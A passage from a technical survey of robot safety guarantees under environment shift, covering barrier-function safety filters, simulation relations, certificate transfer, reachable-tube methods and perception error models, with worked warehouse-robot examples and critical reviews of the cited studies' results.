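A machine can also stay safe without following its model's path, as long as it never crosses into danger. A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the warehouse robot near a rack, $h$ can be the distance between them. The controller must keep

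$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa\,h$$

where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the robot may approach. With $\kappa=0.5$ per second, the robot may close in at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at 0.25 metres per second when it is half a metre away. The condition implies $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so the distance never becomes negative.

If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function. Engineers can then add a safety filter, which replaces each command from the policy with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. The proof depends only on the filtered command, so the policy can be a neural network whose workings are not understood, or one retrained for site B.

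The filter still needs a model to predict how a command changes $h$. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) uses a very simple one, a point that can change to any velocity instantly. The filter chooses a safe velocity for the point, and the machine's existing motor controller drives the machine toward that velocity. The paper assumes that the difference between the actual and the safe velocity shrinks exponentially at some rate $\lambda$.

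Their theorem says that safety carries over to the full machine if $\lambda>\kappa$ and the machine starts far enough from danger. When $h$ is a distance and the velocity error starts at $\dot e_0$ and shrinks steadily, the required starting distance is

$$h(0)\ge\frac{\lVert\dot e_0\rVert}{\lambda-\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\lambda=2.5$ per second, a robot whose initial velocity is wrong by 1 metre per second must start at least half a metre from the rack.

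Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated point robot whose controller has a gain of 1 per second. The robot avoided the obstacles with $\kappa$ at 0.1 or 0.2 but not at 0.5 or 1. The failure at 0.5 is consistent with the theorem, which assumes exponential tracking, because this controller lags whenever the safe velocity changes. They also tested the method in a detailed simulation of a Segway and on a real drone and a real four-legged robot.

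*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes the same approach for a drone, a four-legged robot, an arm and a full-scale car. Modeling the four-legged robot as something that steers like a car, instead of as a point, let it move less cautiously and stay safe.

If a velocity error of up to $\delta$ persists, the real machine satisfies only $dh/dt\ge-\kappa h-\delta$, and $h$ can fall as low as $-\delta/\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.5$, a lasting error of 5 centimetres per second could carry the robot 10 centimetres past the edge of the safe set. The simplest fix is to move the edge 10 centimetres further from the rack.

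Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, instead make the filter's condition stricter:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa\,h+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2$$

Here $\nabla h$ measures how strongly $h$ responds to joint movement, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the filter more conservative. If the joint velocities are wrong by at most $\delta$, $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon\delta^2/(4\kappa)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ halves the possible violation.

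They tested this on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid robot. In simulation, they made its parts 20% heavier than the controller assumed and had the hands follow circles that passed through the torso. An ordinary barrier filter prevented about half of the collisions at every setting they tried. With $\varepsilon=10$, the stricter filter prevented all collisions for $\kappa$ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the commands became jerky near the edge of the safe set and collisions returned.

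The real robot weighed 102 kilograms, against 96 in its model. An operator steered its hand towards a box four times with $\varepsilon=30$, and the filter kept the hand and the box apart each time. With $\varepsilon=50$, the robot violated the barrier in all three attempts, by up to 8 centimetres. The barrier used spheres larger than the box, so the physical overlap would have been smaller.

Four attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 53% at 95% confidence. Lee and colleagues also do not calculate a guarantee for the real robot, which would require a value for $\delta$. They start with small settings and increase them until the robot performs adequately. A company that moved such a robot to a new environment would not know whether the old settings were still small enough.

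### Simulation relations and transferred certificates

A simulation relation makes precise the idea that one system can imitate another. It is a set of pairs, each made up of a model state and a machine state, that satisfies three conditions for some tolerance $\tau$:

- Every starting state of the model has a partner among the machine's starting states.
- The outputs of partners, such as their positions, differ by at most $\tau$.
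- Whatever command the model receives, some command for the machine takes the two to states that are partners again.

The interface is the rule that chooses the machine's command. We can apply the third condition repeatedly to show that the machine stays within $\tau$ of the model for the whole run.

For the warehouse robot with $L=0.9$ and a one-step gap of 4 millimetres, "at most 4 centimetres apart" is such a relation, because $0.9\times4+0.4=4$. If the company proves that the model always stays more than 4 centimetres from every rack, the real robot cannot hit one. The company can prove this by repeating the original proof in a modelled warehouse where every rack is 4 centimetres thicker. With $L=1.1$, the same method over 50 steps would need a margin of 4.7 metres, which would leave no usable aisle.

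Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, combine this idea with barrier functions. Their simulation function $V(x_1,x_2)$ measures the mismatch between a model state $x_1$ and a machine state $x_2$. It limits the difference between their outputs and shrinks over time when the interface is in use. If $b_1$ is a barrier function for the model and $\Pi(x_2)$ is the model state that best matches the machine, the transferred barrier function is

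$$b_2(x_2)=b_1\big(\Pi(x_2)\big)-\varphi\big(V(\Pi(x_2),x_2)\big)$$

The margin $\varphi$ is zero when there is no mismatch and grows with it, so a poor match shrinks the safe set. To work, the margin must grow quickly enough. In the simplest case, the mismatch shrinks at rate $c_V$, the model's barrier allows an approach at rate $c_b$, and the remaining difference in dynamics is at most $c_r V$. A sufficient margin is then

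$$\varphi(V)=\frac{c_r}{c_V-c_b}\,V$$

This requires $c_V>c_b$, and Molnar and colleagues need $\lambda>\kappa$ for the same reason. In both cases, the gap between the machine's motion and its model's must shrink faster than the model approaches danger.

The theorem assumes that the best-matching model state is unique and changes smoothly with the machine's state. It also assumes that the remaining difference in dynamics disappears when $V$ is zero. This second assumption rules out lasting errors, such as a worn wheel that pulls the robot to one side even when its position matches the model exactly.

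The proof also assumes that every command satisfies the safety condition, although a barrier function guarantees only that at least one does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the filter will always have a safe command to find, which needs a separate proof. The machine stays safe if the filter finds one at every moment.

Bousias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone, which they modeled as a point that can accelerate in any direction. The drone's original path ran through several spherical obstacles, and the filter steered it around them. But the best-matching model state was the drone's own position and velocity, so the mismatch and the margin were always zero. The researchers credit the margin with the extra clearance around obstacles, but a margin of zero adds none, so the clearance must have come from the enlarged obstacles in the model. The real difference between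 the two systems is that a level drone has to tilt before it can brake sideways. Until the drone tilts, the filter may find no safe command, and the theorem does not cover this case.

### Learning a simulation relation

Finding a simulation relation by hand is difficult for a complicated machine, so Nadali and colleagues train two neural networks to do it. The first receives a pair of states, one from each system, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The pair counts as partners if the number is at least 0.5 and the systems' outputs are within the tolerance. The second network is the interface. The method requires simulators of the two systems and limits on how fast their outputs can change, but not the systems' equations.

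During training, the program lays a grid over all pairs of states whose outputs are close enough. It checks three things on the grid:

- Every starting state of the source system has a partner.
- The first network accepts a pair if the outputs will still be close after one more step, and rejects it otherwise.
- Accepted pairs lead to accepted pairs.

Each check includes a safety margin. The program uses the Lipschitz bounds of both systems and both networks to confirm that the checked values cannot change between grid points by more than this margin. Training continues until every check succeeds. If training never stops, a simulation relation may still exist.

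In the first test, a car model with five state variables imitated one with three. The tolerance was 0.02, and training took 20 minutes with 50 million grid points. In the second, a simplified double pendulum imitated a single one. The tolerance was 0.05, and training took 12 hours. Nadali and colleagues tried neither on hardware. The interface also requires a simulator of the source system running alongside the machine.

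The published numbers do not support the guarantee. With the settings for the car, the third check requires the first network to return at least 1.1, but its output cannot exceed 1. This is probably a misprint, since a weaker check would be enough for the proof. The grid is a more serious problem, because covering every pair of states at the stated spacing of 0.002 would take about $4\times10^{21}$ points. Even if the cars' absolute position made no difference, it would take about $4\times10^{14}$, or eight million times as many as the paper reports. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

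### Policies trained on a simplified machine

Engineers often train a policy on a reduced model that leaves out part of the machine. For a drone, the reduced model may assume that the body takes any requested tilt at once, but on the real drone an inner controller has to turn it. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) calculates how much this simplification reduces safety.

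Their argument has three steps. The tracking error, which is the difference between the requested and actual tilt, shrinks by a factor $a<1$ at each step but grows by at most $b$ times any change in the request. A tracking error of size $e$ changes the distribution of the drone's next position and velocity by at most $Ke$ in total variation. The simulation lemma then adds up these changes over the run. If the policy fails with probability at most $\delta$ in the reduced model, its failure probability on the full machine is at most

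$$\delta+\frac{K\,(e_0+b\,D)}{1-a}$$

where $e_0$ is the initial tracking error and $D$ limits the sum of all changes in the request. A better inner controller has smaller $a$ and $b$. The number of steps does not appear in the formula, but a longer flight with more turns has a larger $D$.

The theorem requires that the drone's position and speed do not affect how it tilts, which may not be true in a strong wind. The two models must also have the same distribution of starting positions and velocities and agree exactly whenever the actual tilt equals the requested one.

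Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to fly a simulated drone to a point on the edge of its permitted area, with $\delta=0.025$. They then tested the policy with inner controllers of different speeds and damping, using 100 starting states for each. The policy left the permitted area only with slow, poorly damped controllers, whose natural frequency was at most 5 radians per second and damping ratio at most 0.6. These controllers also had the largest tracking errors. There were no failures with any other controller, so the failure rate for each of those is below 3% at 95% confidence.

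This agrees with the theorem's general conclusion but doesn't test its formula. The simulated drone has no random disturbances, so even a tiny tracking error gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite $K$ exists for arbitrarily small errors. The training also limited the average share of time spent outside the permitted area, whereas the theorem limits the expected total number of unsafe steps. A policy that briefly leaves the permitted area on every flight could meet the training limit. Rabiei and colleagues did not test the policy on a real drone.

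Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a policy in 2,048 simulated environments. After a move, the policy uses its first observations to estimate which kind of environment it is in. They prove that its expected safety cost is at most the limit used in training plus a term proportional to the error in this estimate. The policy acts less cautiously as the estimate improves.

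In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the policy trained across a range of environments had an average cost of 8.9 in new ones. A policy trained in only one environment averaged 29.6, although it also earned nearly twice the reward. The theorem assumes that the new environment lies within the range used for training. It bounds only the average cost, so individual runs can still be unsafe. All the tests were simulations.

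### A proof about the software alone

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proves a property of the control software over a stated range of inputs, so it doesn't need a limit on the mismatch. For a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, verification certified the safety module for 77.1% of that range. A shield can override the policy's action when necessary.

The researchers moved the policy and its shield from simulation to a real robot indoors without retraining or verifying them again. In 18 runs, the robot had no collisions and completed its task 61.1% of the time. With the shield off, it completed the task equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. On their own, 18 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate with the shield on is below 15.3% at 95% confidence.

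The software is the same in every building, so the proof about it still holds after a move as long as the inputs stay within the stated range. But the proof also assumes that the safety sensors are correctly calibrated. If a sensor places a rack half a metre too far away, its reading can still be within the certified range while the robot drives into the rack.

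## What must be assumed before any bound is possible?

The methods so far depend on assumptions about untested situations. A gap function needs a limit on how sharply the error can change between samples, and a density-ratio bound fails if site B produces scenarios that site A never did. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such an assumption. One-step trials on a new floor cannot, by themselves, bound how the robot will move in states they didn't cover.

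### Two robots that fit the same data

The proof concerns a company that has a model of its machine and a few one-step trials on the real one. The company wants to check a fixed sequence of commands, such as an action chunk from a learned policy, before the machine carries it out. The checking method must either return a reachable tube or refuse to certify the plan.

Suppose the warehouse robot has just arrived at site B. The company runs 300 one-step trials there at speeds up to 1 metre per second, and the model predicts every result exactly. The plan has the robot drive at 1 metre per second, except for a single step at 1.2.

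Two robots could both match the model at every speed up to 1 metre per second, but at 1.2 one might skid 10 centimetres to the left during the step and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Both would have produced the same 300 results, so a deterministic method returns the same tube for both. To be valid for both, that tube must extend at least 10 centimetres to each side. The 300 trials fit robots that skid any distance, even a kilometre, equally well, so no finite tube is valid for all of them.

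In general, let $r(z)$ be the model's error at $z$, a combination of state and command. Start with any smooth error $r_0$ that fits the data, and define two machines by

$$r^{\pm}(z)=r_0(z)\pm a\,\varphi(z)\,e$$

Here $e$ is a direction that matters for safety, such as sideways, and $\varphi$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at one untested point on the plan and 0 at every tested point and every other point on the plan. The machines move together until they reach the bump and are then $2a$ apart, so the tube's half-width must be at least $a$, for every $a$. The bump can be as narrow as needed, so the argument holds even if the nearest trial is very close to the plan.

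Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma, because no deterministic method can have all three of these properties when a plan passes through an untested point:

- The tube contains the path of every machine that fits the data.
- The tube has a finite width.
- The method assumes nothing about the model's error away from the tested points.

### A minimum width for smooth errors

A skid of a kilometre is physically impossible, so the second theorem limits the size of the error, its slope and its curvature. These limits keep the bump small near a trial, because the error has too little room to rise and fall. For small gaps, halving the distance to the nearest trial cuts the largest possible bump to about a quarter of its size.

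The remaining difference still affects the rest of the plan. The tube's half-width at the end must be at least

$$a\,\lVert P\,G\,e\rVert-C\,a^2$$

The matrix $G$ describes how a small difference just after the untested step grows or shrinks by the end of the plan. $P$ keeps only the coordinates that matter for safety, and $C$ corrects for curvature in the motion.

For example, suppose the company assumes that the robot's heading error in one step changes by at most 5 degrees for each metre per second of speed. The trials at 1 metre per second showed no error, so at 1.2 the robot could turn by up to 1 degree either way. If the plan then continues straight for 3 metres, the robot could end up 5 centimetres to either side. If the plan stops after half a metre, the robot would be off by less than 1 centimetre. The longer plan needs a tube six times as wide, even though the data and the assumption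 are the same.

A controller that steers back towards the planned line would reduce this growth, but it could not prevent the first error because it can only react after the step.

For a simulated car with six state variables, Huang and colleagues calculated the minimum width for all 64 suitable combinations of time and direction. The minimum was positive in every case, and the largest half-width was about 3.9 centimetres, at the latest time they considered. The correction $C$ is larger at earlier times, so the theorem's lower bound may be below the true minimum there.

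### ForeReach

Their own method, ForeReach, gives up the third property. The user must supply a Lipschitz bound on the model's error before the check starts, and must state the range of states and commands over which it holds. With one variable, slope limit $L$ and measurement error at most $\sigma$, two trials $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ contradict the bound if

$$|r_i-r_j|>L\,d_{ij}+2\sigma$$

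Suppose the limit is again 5 degrees per metre per second and the measurement error is at most 0.1 degrees. The robot turns 0.1 degrees too far in a trial at 0.8 metres per second and 0.3 degrees too far at 1.0. The bound permits a difference of 1.2 degrees, which is 1.0 for the change in speed plus 0.1 for measurement error in each trial. The actual difference is 0.2 degrees, so the trials don't contradict the bound. A reading of 1.5 degrees at the higher speed would have refuted it.

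If the trials don't contradict the bound, each one limits the error at untested points. From the trial at 1.0, the error at 1.2 must be within 1.1 degrees of 0.3, or between −0.8 and 1.4. If another trial at 1.1 gives 0.4 degrees, the range shrinks to between −0.2 and 1.0. ForeReach takes the overlap of all such ranges, adds it to the model's prediction and calculates the tube one step at a time. If the bound is correct, a completed tube contains the path of every machine that fits the data and the bound.

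ForeReach issues a certificate only if the whole tube avoids every obstacle. Otherwise it refuses and gives one of three reasons:

- The trials contradict the supplied bound.
- The tube leaves the range in which the bound applies, or the method cannot compute a finite limit for the model itself.
- The tube is complete but too wide to show that the machine avoids the obstacles.

The reason helps engineers decide what to do next. A contradiction means they need a different bound or a different limit on measurement error. If the tube is too wide, more trials along the route may be enough.

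### Two simulated benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on two simulated systems, a point mass and a car. The point mass's model leaves out a force that matters mainly at higher speeds, and the car's model ignores the tyres' loss of grip in hard turns. For each system, they compared plans that stay near the observations with plans that enter regions without any. The car's observations included hard turns in one direction, and the plans that left the observed region turned hard in the other.

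With 100 observations of the point mass, ForeReach certified 99.8% of the safe plans near the data and none of the unsupported ones. Global calibration, which computes one error limit from all observations and applies it everywhere, certified every unsupported plan. None of its tubes contained the real path, and half of the certified plans were unsafe.

The table gives results for the car with 400 observations and no measurement noise, averaged over ten repetitions.

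| Method | Unsupported plans: tubes that contain the real path | Supported plans: safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% | 98.3% |
| Global calibration | 4.5% | 98.0% |
| Separate calibration for each region | 90.2% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian-process band, three standard deviations | 10.2% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz reachability method | 100% | 0% |

More data made global calibration worse on the unsupported plans. With 25 observations, 42.2% of its tubes contained the real path, compared with 4.5% with 400 observations. The new observations all came from the familiar region, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about turns in the other direction.

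The 100% for ForeReach covers only tubes that reached the end of the plan. ForeReach refused 94.7% of the unsupported plans earlier because the tube left the permitted range, and the other 5.3% because the tube was too wide. It also had the advantage of a correct Lipschitz bound, which the calibration methods did not receive. Huang and colleagues could confirm that bound from the exact formula for the simulated error, but no company has such a formula for a real robot.

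In another test, a neural network generated the car's plans, 20 steps at a time. ForeReach rejected 5.1% of the quarter of plans closest to the observations and 95.9% of the quarter farthest away. The placement of observations mattered more than their number. With 50 observations along the policy's routes, ForeReach certified 69.4% of the safe plans, about the same share as with 400 observations on a fixed grid.

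ForeReach also needs a good model. When the researchers deliberately made the car's model worse, the share of safe supported plans that ForeReach certified fell below half at a degradation of only 1.4%. For the point mass, the limit was 16.6%.

### When the supplied bound is wrong

Trials can refute a Lipschitz bound but never confirm it, because the function could always be steeper between the tested points than the bound allows. Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters by supplying a bound that was far too low. The true slope was about 32 times the declared limit, but only at speeds above those in the data, so the consistency test did not detect the error. In the case without measurement noise, ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle.

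With noise, it rejected the plan at step 7 only because allowing for noise had widened the tube. Even when the researchers halved the declared limit, the test rejected that limit in only 9 of 140 conditions.

Estimating the limit from the same data does not help. In this example, three established slope estimators returned zero because the error was flat at every observed point. A company that tests its robot only at low speed could make the same mistake if the wheels start to slip at higher speeds.

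### Earlier impossibility results in learning theory

The same kind of argument is older in machine learning. Suppose a company has images from site A with labels that show whether a person is present, and images from site B without labels. It wants a detector that works at site B, a task known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three common assumptions:

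- **Same labels:** an image has the same correct label at both sites. This is the covariate shift assumption.
- **Similar images:** the two sites produce nearly the same mix of images, as measured on the sets where two detectors of the chosen type disagree.
- **A shared detector:** at least one detector of the chosen type makes few errors at both sites.

Earlier work had shown that similar images and a shared detector are together enough for an error bound. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the same-labels assumption cannot replace either one. If that assumption holds but only one of the other two does, then for any learning algorithm and any amount of data, there is a case in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of site B's images.

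Their basic example places the images in order along a line. Site A produces only the odd-numbered images, all labeled 0, and site B produces only the even-numbered ones. The two sets are spread along the line in nearly the same way. No image occurs at both sites, so the same-labels assumption holds whatever the even-numbered labels are. They could all be 0 or all be 1, and the data would look identical. Any detector's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

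No two robot runs are identical in every detail. Assuming that a given scenario ends the same way at both sites therefore does little to bound the error at the new site, unless engineers also assume that similar scenarios end similarly or they cap the density ratio between the two sites.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting old data to match the new site can help or harm. In one example, it reduces the error at the new site from 100% to nearly zero. In another, with the same labelled data and unlabelled inputs but opposite labels at the new site, it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%. The available data do not show which case applies.

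These theorems show that without labels from the new site, no guarantee can hold for every pair of sites that satisfies the stated assumptions. They do not show that adaptation usually fails, or apply once the company has labelled some images from site B. Training a network to produce features that look alike at both sites doesn't avoid the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the old site provides no information.

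Even strong assumptions can leave an enormous need for data, as Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give the details. In one theorem, no input is more than twice as common at the new site as at the old one, and all inputs at the new site have the same label. One labelled example from there would be enough to find it. Without one, the old and new examples together must number at least

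$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error rate and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For a trillion possible inputs and $\varepsilon+\delta=0.25$, that is about 700,000 examples.

The difficulty remains even under a Lipschitz assumption about the labels, because the number of examples required then grows exponentially with the number of variables. This result is about learning a new classifier, so the density-ratio bound still holds for a robot that handles each scenario as it did before.

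Later work can guarantee more by letting the learner refuse, as ForeReach does. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) guarantees few errors on any new distribution if the correct labels follow an unchanged rule from a known, sufficiently simple class, but its method may decline to classify some inputs. The share it declines at the new site is at most the share at the old site plus the total variation distance between the sites, so it may decline everything if the sites have nothing in common.

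In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan test the unlabelled data from the new site, then either reject the whole task or certify a classifier. Their guaranteed error includes a term proportional to $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type achieves at the two sites. They prove that no method of this kind can avoid that term. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. All of these guarantees assume something about the labels at the new site.

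### Where a defensible assumption can come from

Ben-David and colleagues suggest that a useful assumption should be precise enough for mathematics, strong enough to give a guarantee, and simple enough for an expert to judge whether it holds. An engineer can judge whether an assumed range for floor friction holds, but often could not judge an assumed limit on the slope of a neural network's error.

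Physics can turn such a range into a Lipschitz bound. A robot that brakes at $b$ metres per second squared from speed $v$ stops within $v^2/(2b)$. Suppose the model assumes $b=2$, while measurements of the tyres and floor show that $b$ lies between 1 and 2. At speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, the error in the predicted stopping distance then changes by at most

$$\frac{v}{1}-\frac{v}{2}\le0.75\ \text{metres per metre per second}$$

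This holds at untested speeds too, as long as the braking formula and the range are correct. If better measurements narrow the range to 1.8–2.2, the limit falls to about 0.083.

Huang and colleagues tested how such ranges affect the share of safe plans that can be certified. They calculated a bound for the car that holds for every parameter value within a stated tolerance. ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe supported plans with a tolerance of 5%, 97.5% with 10% and 87.0% with 20%. It issued no false certificates for unsupported plans. But the true parameters were at the centre of each range, so the test did not show what happens when a true value lies outside it.

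Manufacturing tolerances can supply some of the ranges. If the wheels' diameters are within 2% of the stated value, for example, the resulting error in a 12-centimetre step is at most 2.4 millimetres. But tolerances describe new parts, so the bound also requires a limit on wear.

A site survey can measure friction, slopes and aisle widths, but only at a finite number of points. It can miss an oil spill between two of those points, just as tests can miss a failure at an untested speed. The company can make its assumption more reliable by changing the site or the robot, for instance by cleaning the floor before every shift or capping the robot's speed at 1 metre per second.

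An assumption is also more useful if data can expose it as false. Huang and colleagues compared six kinds of assumption and found only two that one-step data can refute and that would also support a guarantee away from the data. These are a Lipschitz bound and the assumption that the error is a linear function of state and command. Linearity is a much stronger assumption. With sufficiently varied trials, it limits the error everywhere, but it would be wrong for a robot whose wheels suddenly start to slip.

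### Whether the worst case is too strict

An engineer might object that real robots do not have a hidden fault at exactly the point where a plan passes between two trials. The warehouse robot is also allowed to fail in 0.2% of scenarios, so it does not need a tube that covers every conceivable machine. Under the strict standard, with only 25 observations, ForeReach certified just 49% of the car's safe plans near the data.

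An engineer who dismisses carefully placed faults is making an assumption about the robot, which is what the theorem requires. Writing the assumption down lets other people check it. Global calibration also failed without such a fault. The car's tyres lost grip in hard turns, as real tyres do, and the method had seen only turns in the other direction. Untested points also do not always occur at random, because a policy trained in a simulator may steer the robot toward states where the simulator is too optimistic.

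I think the worst-case standard makes most sense for individual plans, when refusing one has little downside. A stationary robot can wait or choose a slower route that stays closer to the tested speeds. If the robot is already moving, stopping is also a plan, and someone must show that this is safe.

For an overall failure rate, the company can instead rely on independent runs at site B. It then needs no Lipschitz bound, but it must assume that later runs come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

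## What happens when the new environment changes what the sensors see?

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified a small racing car that steers itself along a square track of hallways. Its only sensor is a LiDAR scanner, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A neural network turns these distances into steering commands. They modelled the car's motion and used geometry to calculate what each ray should measure between flat walls. For seven networks that use 21 rays, a verification tool proved that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run through a turn, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range.

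They then tested these networks on the real car, along with five others for which the tool had crashed or run out of time. The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it also had shiny surfaces. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows that a ray reflected by such a surface appears as a gap in the scan, as if there were an opening in the wall. Each network drove ten runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit no wall.

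| Networks | Shiny surfaces covered | Shiny surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two verified networks, trained with the algorithm DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five verified networks, trained with the algorithm TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five unverified networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The proofs are still correct, because they concern a car whose scanner works as the geometry predicts. But all seven verified networks had the same proof, and two of them crashed in 18 of 20 runs once the surfaces were uncovered. The tool works through the starting range in small pieces, and it needed smaller pieces for those two networks (0.2 centimetres) than for the other five (0.5 centimetres), which suggests that the two steer more erratically. Piece size is an unreliable warning of crashes, though, because two networks that the tool could not verify even with 0.1-centimetre pieces avoided the walls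 in 8 of 10 uncovered runs each.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. Four networks then finished between 24% and 83% of their runs safely. The team could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

### Replacing the sensor with a model of its errors

The company in the warehouse example can measure the floor friction at site B and put the result into its braking formula, but it has no such formula for a camera. An image has thousands of pixels, whose values depend on lamps, paint, dust on the lens and the workers' clothes as well as on where the robot is. Many verifiers therefore replace the camera and its neural network with a perception error model, which gives the probability of each reading in each true state. For example, it might give a 1% probability that the detector misses a worker five metres away. The controller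 and the robot's motion still have equations, so a verifier can combine them with the error model.

Engineers fit the error model to images from one place, and the error rates may differ elsewhere. The earlier bounds that compare how often each scenario occurs at two sites can therefore fail if the scenario descriptions leave out the lighting.

### A separate error model for each condition

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) fit a separate error model for each operating condition. Their main example is TaxiNet, a neural network used in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline. It classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

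They divide the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states. Let $C_e(s,y)$ be the number of images taken in condition $e$ and state $s$ for which the network reports $y$. The error model is then

$$q_e(y\mid s)=\frac{C_e(s,y)}{\sum_{y'}C_e(s,y')}$$

In the dark images of a centred, straight aircraft, the network gave the correct reading 499 times, but 621 times it reported that the aircraft was turned to one side. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step is

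$$P_e(s,s')=\sum_y q_e(y\mid s)\,\big[f(s,g(y))=s'\big]$$

where $g(y)$ is the controller's command after reading $y$ and $f$ gives the aircraft's next state. The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Repeating this step gives the probability that the aircraft fails, which means that it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

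Watson and colleagues calculated this probability for two 20-step stretches. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | One model for all images | 30.7% |

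A single model fitted to all the images would overstate the danger tenfold at a bright airport and understate it by almost half at a dark one. Its estimate depends on how many dark images the original dataset happened to contain.

Often nobody knows in advance in what order the conditions will occur. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. Engineers look for a requirement on the aircraft's likely starting states that passes two checks in every condition. If the aircraft meets the requirement at the start of a stretch, it must fail during that stretch with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If it does not fail, it must meet the requirement again at the end. Over $k$ stretches in any order, the failure probability is then at most

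$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If every stretch is bright, the proof holds with $\varepsilon=0.01$, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten stretches. If each stretch can be bright or dark, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306 and the ten-stretch limit rises to 97%.

In their second example, a simulated racing car, the conditions are left turns, right turns and straights. The rule applies to any track built from these pieces, so a new layout needs no new sensor data. But the layout matters a great deal. From a typical start, the car fails with a probability of at most 6.9% over four right turns but up to 33.8% over four left turns. The rule is also loose, with a limit of 43% after four pieces on tracks made only of right turns and straights. Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the high probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse.

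Two weaknesses of the error model matter more in a warehouse. It treats the shares counted in the data as exact probabilities, so a misreading that never occurred there gets a probability of zero. It also draws each reading independently of the earlier ones. If a camera misses a worker in 10% of images, the model gives five misses in a row a probability of one in 100,000. If glare from a lamp causes the misses and lasts for all five images, the real probability is close to 10%.

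### From a single error rate to a range

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with inexact counts by giving each error rate a range. They study a car that brakes when its detector reports an obstacle. They sort the images into bands by distance and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each band. This interval covers only the average over the band, although the detector may work better at the near end than at the far end. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within the band, and widen the interval by that amount $\delta$ on both sides:

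$$[\,p_{\text{low}}-\delta,\ p_{\text{high}}+\delta\,]$$

The average lies between the band's lowest and highest detection probabilities. If those probabilities differ by at most $\delta$, the widened interval contains both. This works only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within the band as the real detector does.

They tested this with an artificial detector that notices an obstacle 35 metres away half the time. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The calculated range for the car's safety contained the true value at every band width they tried with the widening, but only at very narrow band widths without it. The artificial detector followed exactly the type of curve they fitted, so this test did not cover real detectors that deviate from it. They also applied the method to a real object detector, YOLO11, in a driving simulator, and report that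 the assumption largely held in their case studies.

A verifier can then look for the worst error rates within the ranges. If the robot is safe enough even with those, the proof covers every site where the error rates stay inside the ranges. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use this method to move a proof to a new environment. They build the ranges from data at the old site, prove a minimum probability of safety, and then check data from the new site against the ranges.

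For the check, they start from a uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally plausible, and update it with the new readings. For each state $s$, this gives the probability that the new error rates $p_s$ lie inside the old ranges $\Delta_s$:

$$c_s=\Pr\big(p_s\in\Delta_s\mid\text{readings at the new site}\big)$$

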